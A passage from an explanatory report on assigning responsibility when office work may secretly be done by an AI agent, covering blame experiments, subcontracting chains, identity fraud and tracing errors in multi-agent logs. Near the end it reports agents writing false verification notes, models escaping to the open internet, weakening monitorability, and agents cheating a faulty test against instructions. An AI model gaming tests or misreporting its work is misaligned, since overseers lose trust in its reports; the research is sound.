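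Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, since a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. A larger contribution may strengthen someone's duty to answer, or make it sensible to question them first.

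A complex AI system may have too many answerable people to question, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can resolve this dilemma by volunteering to answer, which makes it fair for others to single them out. The staffing firm could do this even after the fraud by agreeing to answer for whatever Dana did.

The dilemma is less serious in Dana's case than in the case of a self-driving car. Within a week, the company could probably question the manager, the form's designer, the staffing firm and whoever operated the account, although it may not be able to find the operator.

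Kiener and Matthias disagree partly because they set different conditions for responsibility. Matthias requires knowledge and control, while Kiener's answerability requires neither foresight of the particular harm nor fault. A critic could accept Kiener's account of answerability and still think nobody deserves blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for harms, it is unclear why we would also need someone to blame, although their answers might reveal that someone was at fault.

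That reply is less convincing for a company that wants its money back, and accountability in Bovens's sense includes consequences as well as explanations.

### The nearest human

When many people could be held responsible for a mistake, the one who gets blamed may simply be the easiest to find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had only limited control over. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

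One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and at that altitude the crew had time to do it.

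The plane's design made this harder. The pilots could not feel each other's movements through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

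French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish also argues that certification rules bias judgments against pilots, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a handover goes wrong despite that warning time, the rules treat the failure as the pilot's.

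Elish acknowledges that the pilots made a fatal mistake but argues that they received more of the blame than their share of control justified. The article draws on a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens, and it includes a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about it.

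Dana's manager is in a weaker position than those technicians because the approval carries the manager's name and a time, which the company will see on the first day of any inquiry. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the manager could have done. A manager who had the supplier's number and ten minutes to call had real control over the payment. But if the company expected hundreds of approvals a day and left no time for calls, the manager had little control, and the signature mainly gave the company someone to blame.

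The clerk may be a crumple zone too, if Dana is a person who covers for an agent. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, people in this position also quietly correct errors before they cause harm, while others credit the AI for the reliability. A clerk who fixed 50 of the agent's mistakes and missed one could be blamed for that one and get no credit for the rest.

### Blame in human–AI teams

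*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found, in four studies with 1,801 participants in total, that people put more of the blame on the human. This is surprising because many people distrust algorithms, especially in moral matters, and most would rather blame something else than themselves.

Participants read about a team that processed loans at a bank, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for an error, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Some participants imagined being on the team, and others judged it from outside. Both groups divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the human (or, in a team of two people, one particular human) was entirely responsible.

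| Study and error | Who judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Team member | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Observer | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans that clients couldn't afford | Team member | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
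| 4: discriminatory lending | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Team member | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The human's share of the blame was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate, even when participants judged themselves. The seriousness of the error, from falsifying records down to a filing mistake that made colleagues work overtime, made no clear difference.

In the first study, people with an AI teammate gave themselves slightly less than half of the blame, but they passed less of it on than people with a human colleague did. Their answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with 24 for people with a human teammate. The averages therefore conceal some people who blamed mostly the human and others who blamed mostly the AI.

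Nyilasy and colleagues think the main reason is perceived autonomy, or how much freedom each teammate seems to have to choose what to do. People may see an AI as working within limits others have set, which leaves the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, participants rated the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average effect.

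Even that share is uncertain, because the researchers didn't vary autonomy themselves, and participants rated it just after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders. Some may have decided whom to blame and then chosen autonomy ratings to match. Two other explanations had less support. People with an AI teammate did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and although they thought the AI had less of a mind, this did not predict how they assigned responsibility.

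Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so readers can't check whether they chose their analyses in advance. This matters most for the first study, whose result only just reached statistical significance. The other three found larger effects that chance is unlikely to explain. But every story involved bank lending, and the answers had no real consequences for anyone.

The slider also made participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility, an approach Kiener rejects. Every point they took from the AI went to the human. They couldn't blame the vendor that built the system or the executive who bought it. Some participants may have given points to the human teammate because they thought people in general, not software, should answer for the error.

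### When the AI explains itself

Explanations may move responsibility in the other direction. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

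People who saw these explanations found the AI more transparent, and people who found it more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held it more responsible were also more likely to abandon a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. On average, participants did this about once across the 12 cars.

The evidence for the whole chain is weaker than this sounds. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, and the direct correlation between seeing them and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. Participants also answered the questions about responsibility after judging the cars, so they may have relied on the AI first and then held it responsible because they had relied on it.

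If the effect is real, it could matter when Dana's manager asks for an explanation. A fluent account of how Dana checked the email and updated the record might make it seem that the software made the decision and the manager's approval was a formality.

### Why "AI employees" may attract more blame

Wiles and colleagues found weak evidence that, at companies with AI agents on their org charts, calling an AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" moves accountability from managers to the AI. This seems to conflict with the results from the lending stories, but there Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one.

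Both results could hold for the same person. In an invented example, a manager accepts 70 points of responsibility for a budget drafted with an AI tool, 60 if an "AI employee" drafted it and 50 if a human colleague did. The manager takes more responsibility when working with either kind of AI than with a person, but less when the AI has a job title than when it doesn't. Perceived autonomy would explain this order, because an AI employee seems freer to make decisions than a tool, and a human employee seems freer still. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

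The tasks differed as well. Participants in the lending studies imagined a harm that an investigation had already attributed to their team. The managers had just done a real checking task, and no harm followed. The managers could also assign some accountability to third parties, which the slider in the lending studies did not allow. People may accept responsibility more readily for an imagined harm than for work they have just done, or the reverse, and these experiments don't show which.

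### If nobody knows what Dana is

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants whether they were dealing with an AI, so the results can only suggest what would happen with Dana.

The simplest prediction is that people who are unsure will give an answer somewhere in between. In the fourth lending study, observers gave the human 64.1 points with an AI teammate and 55.1 with a human one. If colleagues think there is a 30% chance that Dana is an agent, and average the two cases accordingly, they would give the manager

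0.30 × 64.1 + 0.70 × 55.1 ≈ 58 points

The exact number is unreliable, because a manager who approves a payment is not an equal member of a two-person team. People may also settle on whichever possibility seems more likely and assign blame as if they were sure.

Suppose everyone thinks Dana is a human clerk and learns only after the fraud that Dana is an AI agent. The lending studies predict that blame will shift toward the manager by perhaps nine points. That would be perverse, because the manager did the same thing either way and had less chance to take precautions than a manager who knew about the agent from the start.

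Two things could have the opposite effect. If the company had given Dana a job title and a place on the org chart, its staff may have come to see Dana as an independent worker. Results from Wiles and colleagues weakly suggest that they would then leave more of the blame with Dana. People may also blame whoever hid the agent. The staffing firm would be like the workers in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whose AI use somebody else exposed. The lending studies couldn't detect this reaction because their slider had no option for a third party.

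If Dana turns out to be a human clerk, the prediction reverses, and some of the manager's share of the blame moves to Dana. The manager therefore has a reason to hope that Dana is a person. The staffing firm may prefer to say that Dana is software, unless it has already spent months saying that Dana is a person. Their argument over what Dana is could easily distract the company from asking who could have phoned the supplier and who decided that nobody had to.

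## What happens to responsibility when work passes through contractors and platforms?

The company hired Dana through a staffing firm, so the manager's questions go to people who may know little more about Dana than the manager does. Each intermediary takes a share of the money and passes on only part of what it knows. This worsens the problem of many hands, because the people who contributed to a mistake work for different employers and may never have heard of each other.

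### One day of Dana's work

Suppose the company pays $320 for eight hours of Dana's work. The staffing firm keeps $120 and hires a freelancer through an online platform, which takes a $20 fee. The freelancer has an AI agent do most of the job, for $5 in usage charges, and spends an hour looking over the results.

| Party | Share of the $320 | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
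| Company | Pays it | How it wants changes of bank details checked | Who or what does the work |
| Staffing firm | $120 | Which freelancer it hired | How the freelancer works |
| Platform | $20 | The freelancer's ratings and payment details | What happens after the hire |
| Freelancer | $175 | That an agent does the work, and on what instructions | Why the company wants suppliers phoned |
| Agent's provider | $5 | What the agent received and wrote, if it keeps logs | That a payment went astray |

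With the agent, the freelancer earns $175 for one hour of work instead of $180 for eight. Disclosing the agent would invite the firm to cut the rate, and people are also trusted less when they disclose AI use. The firm has little reason to ask, because it bills eight hours either way and might have to tell the company what it learned.

For the manager to find out, the freelancer must tell the staffing firm's recruiter, who must tell the firm's account manager, who must tell the company's purchasing department, which must tell the manager. If each of these four links passes on the news 80% of the time after receiving it, the probability that it reaches the manager is

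0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

For the news to reach the manager 80% of the time, each link would have to pass it on about 95% of the time. If one link never does, the manager won't hear it, however honest the others are. The manager also can't conclude much from silence. If agents do the work behind half of all such accounts, a manager who has heard nothing should still think there is a 37% chance that Dana's is one of them.

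Instructions can also get lost on the way down. The company's rule about phoning suppliers has to pass through the same four links and then into the agent's instructions. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of passing the rule on, it reaches the agent 33% of the time. The agent may instead receive a garbled version, since "Phone the supplier on the number we hold and note that you did" can easily become "fill in the confirmation note".

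### Workers who pass off AI output as their own

The best measurements of how often contract workers use AI come from crowd work, in which people do short online tasks for strangers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a text. Summarising is an obvious task to give to a chatbot, so the estimate may not apply to other work.

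Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged workers who copied its questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted in every written answer, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 83.7% of workers on Mechanical Turk but only 8% (four of 50) on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics. The samples were small, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm that the flagged workers had used AI.

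Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had much more direct evidence. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, they matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly against records of 712,930 tasks those workers had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

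The true rate among these workers may be higher, because most of them also used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't have. Still, 1% is reassuring for anyone who buys survey answers on Prolific. The figure is less useful in Dana's case, because a platform average means little when a few workers do most of the passing off. Sehgal and colleagues also found AI help more often in longer and better-paid tasks, and they excluded tasks of more than two hours, so their figure doesn't cover work like an eight-hour clerical contract.

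Crowd workers seldom admit to using AI. Xu and Malkin asked 150 workers on Prolific whether they had used it and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. None said yes, although copying and pasting showed that five of them had. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had bought written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses, only nine said that workers had volunteered that they used AI.

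Clients rarely penalize workers for using AI. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues studied, clients approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. In 60 decided cases, the client's instructions explicitly banned AI, which the researchers could tell because the ban appeared in the worker's conversation with ChatGPT. The clients paid for all 60 submissions.

### Workers under false names

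A freelancer may also lie about who they are. From about 2021 to October 2024, North Korean IT workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme earned over $5 million for North Korea's government and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

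The companies sent laptops to what they believed were their new employees' homes. Helpers in the United States kept the laptops running in "laptop farms" and attached devices that let people overseas control them. The organisers also set up shell companies to make the workers appear to work for legitimate American firms. Six helpers shared nearly $700,000, roughly 14% of the revenue. A judge sentenced two of them to 108 and 92 months in prison.

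The schemes have continued. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, the seizure of about 187 devices, and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that two Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million a year for all such schemes. Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found, so an employer can't use them to estimate how likely any one applicant is to be an impostor.

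The FBI warned in July 2025 that contract work is a common way for North Korea's fraudulent IT workers to get into companies. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* quotes a further warning that one person may pass the interview and another do the job. The client relies on the staffing firm's identity check, but the firm may have checked someone who never does the work.

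A laptop farm would hide an AI agent as well as it hides a person in another country. In both cases, the client sees an American computer doing the work under the right name. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) lists warning signs for employers, including remote-control software and a reluctance to join unplanned video calls. These signs may reveal that a laptop is controlled from elsewhere, but the software alone wouldn't show whether a person or a program controls it.

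### People behind a service sold as AI

Companies can also pass off human work as AI. The shopping app Nate promised to use its own AI to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap, and its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. The indictment, as described in the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the app completed effectively no purchases automatically and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders.

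Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain unproven. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, said pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November 2026. It described the case as the first about false claims of AI to head towards a trial instead of a settlement. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, settled an earlier case of this kind. The US securities regulator alleged that the vast majority of those orders needed human intervention (Holland & Knight, 2025).

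If the allegations are true, Nate's contractors knew how orders were completed and a company dashboard showed the automation rate, so nobody there needed to investigate to find out. The indictment alleges that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard, called the figures a trade secret and told employees to keep them quiet. In the earlier arithmetic, he would be a link that passed on the truth 0% of the time, and he was also the person talking to investors. A customer whose order failed would have reported a software bug, not knowing there was a person to ask.

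### A known firm and an undisclosed tool

Even a short contracting chain can hide AI use. In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a review of welfare compliance to the federal employment department, under a contract that CFO Dive values at about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic who studies welfare, noticed errors in the review. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, says the errors included references to academic work that doesn't exist.

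A corrected version replaced the 4 July report on 26 September, according to a note in the new version quoted in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025). The errors had stood for 12 weeks. Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value.

The corrected report also disclosed that Deloitte had used tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, the department had licensed those tools and hosted them in its own cloud account. It isn't clear whether the officials who commissioned the review knew this when they read the original report, which never mentioned AI.

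Accountability worked better here than it would for Dana, because the client knew whom to call and the supplier had money and a reputation to protect. Even so, the refund came only after an outsider who knew the literature read the footnotes, and Dana's notes have no such reader.

### What agents change about outsourcing

Companies had trouble overseeing contractors long before they had AI. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis describes how Boeing had suppliers around the world build major sections of its 787 airliner. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget, partly because outsourcing had made it harder for Boeing to see problems and fix them where they began.

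His other example is Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson, one of its traders, could hide enormous losses because he also controlled the office that processed his trades, and it was unclear who was supposed to supervise him. Dana's job has the same flaw, because whoever changes the bank details also certifies that someone checked them. Having somebody else certify the check would help whether Dana is a person or a program.

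Spinellis argues that delegating to an AI agent is much like delegating to a person or a supplier. The principal must state the result it wants, grant only the authority the job needs, monitor progress, verify the output and remain accountable for it. He thinks much of the hostility to AI delegation is a moral panic, but he would still not let agents take final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions, which would rule out much of what Dana does.

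Spinellis's advice is sensible for a company that has decided to use an agent, but Dana's company never made that decision. A freelancer two contracts away may have made it, without any of the recommended limits or tests and without telling anyone who could add them.

Agents also make subcontracting chains longer. Each person in a chain has to be paid, so a freelancer who earns $180 a day and pays another clerk $170 to do the work keeps only $10. With an agent that costs $5, the freelancer keeps $175, and the agent could hand parts of the job to other agents. The chain then includes the agent's provider, who can change how the model behaves without anyone higher up noticing.

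Spinellis points out that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one, so a misunderstanding can spread through the supplier records before the next weekly call with the staffing firm. He also thinks an agent is less likely than a clerk to stop and object that an instruction makes no sense.

When an ordinary contractor makes a mistake, somebody at the end of the chain usually remembers doing the work, even if that person is hard to find. If a freelancer has handed the work to an AI agent, the company may find only the freelancer, who can honestly say they never read the supplier's email but who also decided that no person would read it.

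### Contract terms that nobody can check

The obvious remedy is a contract clause. The company could require the staffing firm to disclose any use of AI and to put the same duty in its contracts with freelancers, which lawyers call a flow-down clause. Everyone in the chain would then have to disclose AI use, but the freelancers at the bottom have the most to lose by being honest. The wording is also a problem, because if "any use of AI" includes a spelling checker, everyone will declare it and the manager will learn nothing from the declarations.

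An outright ban on AI has the same weakness. Clients paid for all 60 submissions that broke a ban, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 5% if the cases were independent. At a 5% risk of losing the fee, a worker gains by breaking the ban whenever AI saves effort worth more than 5% of the fee. A platform could change this calculation by closing offenders' accounts, but it would have to detect them. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions, and Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

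Warranties look stronger. The staffing firm could promise that a person phones the supplier before every change of bank details, and agree to pay for losses if that turns out to be false. The promise binds the firm even if the freelancer deceived it, so the firm has a reason to investigate. But the company must still discover and prove the breach, and the firm must be able to pay. At $120 a day, the $48,000 payment equals the firm's takings from Dana for 400 working days. A shell company like those in the North Korean scheme would sign any warranty. A later section covers liability law, which determines who owes what without such a promise.

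Audit rights let the client inspect a supplier's records, but they normally bind only whoever signed the contract. The company may therefore have the right to inspect the staffing firm's files but not the freelancer's laptop, where the agent runs. Sehgal and colleagues had workers' private chat histories and submission times, which is roughly what an auditor would want, but only because the workers volunteered them. Even then, they couldn't see workers' use of other AI services or confirm what the workers had finally submitted.

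The company could also forbid subcontracting without its written consent. A freelancer may sincerely think the clause covers only other people, so it should name AI agents if the company means to include them. Even then, the login and address would look the same after a breach of the clause, so they wouldn't reveal it. The laptop farms got around a stricter requirement that a particular person work from a particular country.

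These terms are still useful after a loss, because they settle arguments about who promised what. But a term can affect what happens beforehand only if it concerns something the company can observe. For example, the company could phone a few suppliers at random and ask whether anyone had called them about their new bank details. It would not need anyone's permission, and nobody in the chain could fake the answers without the suppliers' help.

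### When the client only wants the result

There is a respectable case for not caring how a contractor does the work. A client who agrees to a fixed price for a result has chosen not to manage the work, and a supplier who finds a cheaper way to produce the same result is entitled to the savings. People don't ask which machines their print shop uses. A fixed price also removes one reason for secrecy. A freelancer who bills eight hours for one hour's work is overcharging, but if they charge $180 for a finished batch of invoices, finishing early is just efficient.

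The argument works when the client can easily check the result on delivery, when the supplier can repair or compensate for any damage, and when the method isn't part of what the client is buying. It applies to typing 200 receipts into a spreadsheet, if the receipts aren't confidential. It also applies to much of what Nate sold to shoppers. They wanted trainers and got them, though some might have minded that call-centre workers were handling their orders. But the method mattered to Nate's investors, who had put in money on the understanding that software would handle the orders, because an order that needs a person costs about as much the millionth time as the first.

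RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes a department spokesman who said that the substance of Deloitte's review stood and its recommendations hadn't changed. A critic replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. False references don't prove the recommendations wrong, but the critic has the better argument because readers can't test a policy review directly and have to judge it largely by its evidence and reasoning.

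In other cases, the client is paying almost entirely for how the work is done. In about 55% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, ChatGPT had supplied an opinion, preference or other personal answer. However well written, these answers were worthless to a researcher who wanted to know what a person thought. A company that hires a North Korean programmer who uses a false name may get excellent code, but it also gives the programmer access to its systems and funds a weapons programme.

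Dana's job includes both kinds of work. The company could buy invoice entry at a fixed price per invoice and ignore how Dana does it, because it can compare each entry with the purchase order. It can't buy a "Confirmed with supplier" note that way, because the manager can test the note only by phoning the supplier, and after that call no longer needs the note.

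## How can an error be traced to the person or program that caused it?

Before the company can decide who should answer for the $48,000, it must find out which step went wrong and which person or program took it. This is called error attribution. It usually starts with the but-for test, which counts a step as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

In the Dana case, the fraudster's email, the change to the supplier's record and the manager's approval all pass this test. The note "Confirmed with supplier" was false, but it passes only if the manager wouldn't have approved the payment without it. The logs don't show what the manager would have done without the note. The test also doesn't rank the causes it identifies.

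### When two approvers miss the same error

Suppose a second approver also read the note and approved the payment. If the payment needed both approvals, either the manager or the second approver could have stopped it alone, so each approval passes the but-for test. But suppose the software pays at the end of the day if at least one of them has approved. If only one had refused, the other's approval would still have released the money. The but-for test then implies that neither approval caused the loss, which can't be right.

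The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking what else would have to change before a step made the difference. If the smallest number of other changes is *k*, the step's degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

A step that could never have made the difference has a degree of responsibility of zero. In the main example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. For one voter to be decisive, five of the others would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5. So *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority would have had a degree of 1.

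| Approval rule in the Dana case | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each approver's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0 | 1 |
| Two approvers, and both must approve | 0 | 1 |
| Two approvers, and one approval is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Five approvers, and one approval is enough | 4 | 1/5 |

An approver who can block a payment is fully responsible for it, no matter how many others can also block it. Each approver's responsibility falls only when the approvers can substitute for each other, and in that case the extra approvers don't make the payment safer. The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so the company can't use them to divide the $48,000.

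Responsibility can also depend on timing. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero, while Suzy's is 1/2 because the outcome would have depended on her throw only if Billy hadn't thrown. Likewise, if the first approval releases the money immediately, an approval five minutes later is just as careless but doesn't cause the release.

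The formula is applied with all the facts known, but the approvers did not have all the facts. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew or should have known. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to change bank details is fraudulent, but the rate is 1 in 10 when the sender's address is misspelled. If a sole approver accepts a fraudulent request, their degree of responsibility for the loss is 1, whatever the approver knew. The degree of blame is 0.001 for an approver who had no way to see the email, and 0.1 for one who should have noticed the misspelling.

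These definitions leave out intentions and what else a person could have done, so Chockler and Halpern don't offer them as a complete account of moral responsibility. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate it. But the formula gives the same result whether a step belongs to a person or a program, while participants in the bank-lending experiments gave a human more of the blame when the teammate was an AI. People's judgements about causes also depend on what is normal, and Halpern (2014) adds this factor to a later version of the theory in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. For example, a false note may stand out as a cause more than an approval that the manager gives a hundred times a day.

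### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

If an AI agent did Dana's work, perhaps with help from other agents, the investigator may have a log of everything they wrote and did. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the faulty step in such logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test, Who&When, built from 184 failed tasks by 127 teams of agents. Three experts read the logs and marked the "decisive error", the step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. If there were several, they chose the earliest. This took them 84 hours, nearly half an hour per log, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

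The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models named the agent at fault most accurately when they read the whole log at once, and were right 53.5% of the time. They found the exact step most accurately when they read one step at a time, but were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

The best methods of 2026 do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and estimates which correction would have saved the task. In one log, the task was to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent correctly retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place (step 12), a second agent left that film out of its comparison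 (step 16), and the team answered five instead of six (step 19). The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, rather than the retrieval at step 12 or the wrong answer at step 19.

Newer models explain part of the improvement, but better methods also help. With the same recent model, GLM-5.2, the best of the 2025 methods found the exact step 31.5% of the time, and DeFA found it 52.7% of the time. Better methods help older models too. With GPT-4o, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the step in 50.0% of the logs from automatically designed teams and 32.8% of the longer logs from a human-designed team.

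Methods for tracing errors score highest on artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, that contains 12,326 of them. Each is a run that originally succeeded but failed once an error was inserted. This applies the but-for test experimentally, so the right answer doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. But inserted errors may be unusually easy to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) located the exact step for 90.9% of inserted errors but only 27.1% of the errors in a set of natural failures. The artificial runs were also shorter, averaging about six records to choose from, compared with 27 in the natural ones.

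Real office work may be more like the failures in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps. The table compares the paper's best result with results on other kinds of failure.

| Failures | Source of the result | Agent or role correct | Exact step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
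| Who&When, 2026 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Inserted errors (300 runs) | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Long natural failures | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The 51.1% is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the role most often at fault in that type of task would have scored 40.3%. Stronger models helped only a little, identifying the exact step in at most 31.5% of a sample of 200 of the long failures, up from 27.0%.

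People also struggle to trace errors in these logs. When two annotators independently labelled the same long failure, they agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. Some failures may have more than one defensible explanation, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several. An investigator can reasonably use an automatic method to decide which steps to read first, but at these error rates it would be reckless to discipline or bill anyone based on its answer alone.

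The convention of choosing the earliest decisive error also needs care outside engineering. It helps engineers find where the trouble began, but an investigator using it in the Dana case would blame whoever changed the bank details and always excuse the manager, because the approval came later. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives both steps a degree of responsibility of 1.

The rule for long failures is useful when work passes down a contracting chain. If a recipient faithfully carries out an instruction that already contains the error, the error should be traced to the instruction. If the freelancer told the agent to "fill in the confirmation note" and never mentioned a phone call, the faulty step is the freelancer's. An investigator who has the agent's log but not its instructions would blame the agent.

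### Questioning a person and rerunning a program

If Dana is a clerk, the investigator can ask what happened and may learn things that aren't in any log, such as that the supplier's line was busy or that a supervisor said not to bother calling. But people remember selectively, and a clerk who could lose the contract has a reason to remember making a call. Phone records can show whether Dana called, but not what Dana would have done with clearer instructions. The company can't find that out by repeating the day, because Dana now knows the email was a fraud.

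An investigator can rerun the agent on the same email, with no knowledge of the fraud, in a copy of the supplier system where no real money moves. Suppose the agent writes a false note in 6 of 20 reruns, but in none of 20 more after the investigator adds "Do not write this unless you have a record of the call" to its instructions. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The missing sentence was therefore probably a cause, and whoever wrote the instructions should explain why it was left out.

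Reruns also have limits. An agent's outputs vary, so 6 false notes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Reruns show what the agent tends to do, which may differ from what it did on the day of the fraud. They also require the same model, instructions and inputs, and the developer may have retired the model by then. An agent's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acted. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

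Software can search the records of other software, and can cover far more conversations than a company could ask its staff about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic used such a search to find which of its models had reached the open internet.

If Dana is a clerk who uses a chatbot, the investigator needs both the clerk's account and the chat history. The clerk can explain why they trusted the chatbot's answer, and the chat history can show whether they remember that answer correctly. If nobody knows whether Dana is a human or an AI, the investigator can't tell whether to interview a person or rerun a program, and asking Dana won't resolve the question.

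### When one agent copies another

Identifying which agent made an error may not reveal why. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents' instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code to trick the test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

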